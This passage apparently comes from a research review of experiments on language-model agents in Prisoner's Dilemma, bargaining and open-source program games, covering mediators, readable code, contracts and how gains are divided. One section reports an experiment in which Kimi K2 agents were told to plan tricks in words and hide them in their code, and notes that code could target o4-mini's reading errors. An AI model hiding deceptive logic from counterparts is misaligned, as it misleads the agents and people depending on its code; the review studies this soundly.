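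The largest gain, 31 percentage points, came from a prompt in which a respected mediator recommended the cooperative action. Unlike the mediators in the previous experiment, this one only gave nonbinding advice and didn't act for the players. The models may have cooperated partly because they were told to. Their behavior also depended on how the game was presented. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, the 15 models in the main test cooperated with their copies 47% of the time, but when the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, most models defected almost every time.

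### Programs that the counterpart can read

Readable code helps an agent only if the agent can work out what the code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, from 23 to 278 lines long. Twelve models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop models from recognising well-known strategies, the researchers removed the comments and replaced descriptive class names with meaningless ones. The best model, o4-mini, predicted about 88% of these masked programs correctly, and about 84% when the researchers also replaced every other name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

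Program equilibrium requires Alice to know how Bob's program will respond to hers, but the test covered only responses to constant cooperation. The test programs also came from a public library and were not written to mislead a reader. An agent that wanted to deceive o4-mini could look for the kind of code that model gets wrong, so the 12% error rate may understate the risk.

The second experiment included attempts at deception. Two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of a game on its behalf. Each program received the other's current code as input and could analyse it before choosing a move. Each model then saw the results and the other's code, and wrote a new program. They did this ten times in each run, with ten runs for each pairing. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which agents collect coloured coins on a grid and an agent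 loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour.

The prompts gave the agents one of three aims. Some had to maximise their score, some had to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some could mislead their opponent whenever this helped. The deceptive agents were told to plan any trick in words and then hide it in the code.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other types did, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. All three types did best against cooperative agents, which lost only a few points to the other two. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which successful types spread, the cooperative and the deceptive type could each persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

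It isn't clear how much the readable code contributed to these results. The programs analysed each other's code most in the first match. After that, they mainly responded to each other's moves, while the models used what they had read to rewrite their programs between matches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and so doesn't need to read code. The study didn't include the same matches with the code hidden, so nobody knows whether these agents would have cooperated less.

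*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes storing each learning agent's strategy as source code instead of neural-network weights, because other agents can hardly interpret weights. A language model reads the counterpart's current code, writes a program in reply and improves it using game scores and software tests. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid, but these tasks gave the agents little reason to betray each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the result would depend on the counterpart's code, because the best reply is to defect against CooperateBot but cooperate with DupocBot.

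Transparency has also failed to produce cooperation between learning agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which reinforcement learners (agents that learn from rewards by trial and error) did not converge on a cooperative equilibrium even though they were transparent to each other. Similarly, Oesterheld and colleagues found that their neural networks generally ended up defecting against each other unless they had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves.

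### Whether any experiment varies only the check

None of the comparisons in the table isolates the effect of verification, because none keeps the commitment the same and changes only whether the counterpart can check it.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Why it doesn't isolate verification |
|---|---|---|
| *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* | Whether agents could send messages | No message was binding |
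| Yao and colleagues | Whether agents could talk before buying | No promise was binding |
| Wyse and colleagues | Whether agents had a contract, and in what form | The contract changed what happened in the game as well as what agents knew |
| Tewolde and colleagues | The arrangement that supported cooperation | Each arrangement changed the game |
| Cobben and colleagues | How firm a commitment the prompt described | Nothing bound the counterpart, and the model could check nothing |
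| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | The agents' aims | Agents could read the code in every match |

The demand game would allow a cleaner test. Suppose Alice announces in every game that she will demand 60, but her program demands 60 in half the games and 40 in the rest. In one condition, a language model playing Bob sees only her announcement. In a second, it can also read her program. If it uses the code well, it will demand 40 when her program demands 60, and 60 when her program demands 40. If it sees only the announcement, it can't tell the two kinds of game apart. A third condition, in which the prompt only says that someone has verified Alice's commitment, would separate the effect of checking the commitment from the effect of believing a claim that it was checked.

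Tewolde and colleagues mention games with readable programs as a possible extension of their benchmark. This would test readable code, contracts and mediators with the same models and payoffs, although each would still change the game in a different way.

### When the agents have something to divide

Most of these experiments use social dilemmas, where mutual cooperation is the obvious target and the only difficulty is reaching it. In bargaining, the agents must also choose among outcomes that favour different sides. Cobben and colleagues included 141 stories with this conflict, in which both agents want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Pairs of identical models chose the same option 47% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed coins. When neither agent had a favourite, they did so 80% of the time.

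The coloured board shows more about how models divide a gain. On half of the 80 boards, one agent (the stronger) could reach the goal alone and the other (the weaker) couldn't. An agent that takes a shortest route using only its own chips scores 70, so without a deal the two would get 70 and 0. If both reach the goal by a shortest route, they score a total of 140. If the stronger agent supplies the chip for one of the weaker agent's moves, and the weaker agent supplies the chips for three of the stronger agent's moves, they finish with 80 and 60, and both gain.

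Without contracts, no model reached a result on any of these boards that left both agents better off than acting alone. Automatic contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger agent's. In 49% of these contracts, each agent paid for the same number of squares, despite their unequal positions. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger agent may not have seen how to profit. To benefit from the other agent's payments, it has to leave the route it could take alone and find a new one across squares of the other colour.

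The division was very different when contracts transferred points instead of paying for moves. Under these contracts, an agent could promise to give the other up to 20 of its own points if the promising agent reached the goal. Only one agent received any such points on 39% of the unequal boards, and on 74% for the two Qwen models. Stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points. Software enforced both kinds of contract, so the form of the contract can affect the division even when enforcement is equally reliable.

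In the materials game, Yao and colleagues found that agents often settled for an equal split when another allocation would have given them more in total. This can prevent a dispute over shares, but it wastes part of the possible gain.

These results suggest that enforced contracts can help language models reach bargaining outcomes that promises alone do not, provided the models choose suitable terms. They don't show whether a model would accept 40 after verifying that its counterpart is bound to demand 60, because no experiment gave an agent that kind of commitment. The prompts for Chicken described a counterpart that was bound to swerve, which is the opposite of a commitment to stand firm. The experiments also didn't test what happens when two agents bind themselves to incompatible demands, or whether an agent would choose not to look at its counterpart's commitment.

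The effect of changing the counterpart is also hard to predict. Many of the experiments paired a model with a copy of itself. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the pairs reached the best total outcome 6 percentage points less often on average than identical pairs did. In the materials game, however, mixed pairs generally did better than identical ones when their goals conflicted most. Results may not carry over to later models either. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games without any supporting arrangement, while the newer models almost always defected.
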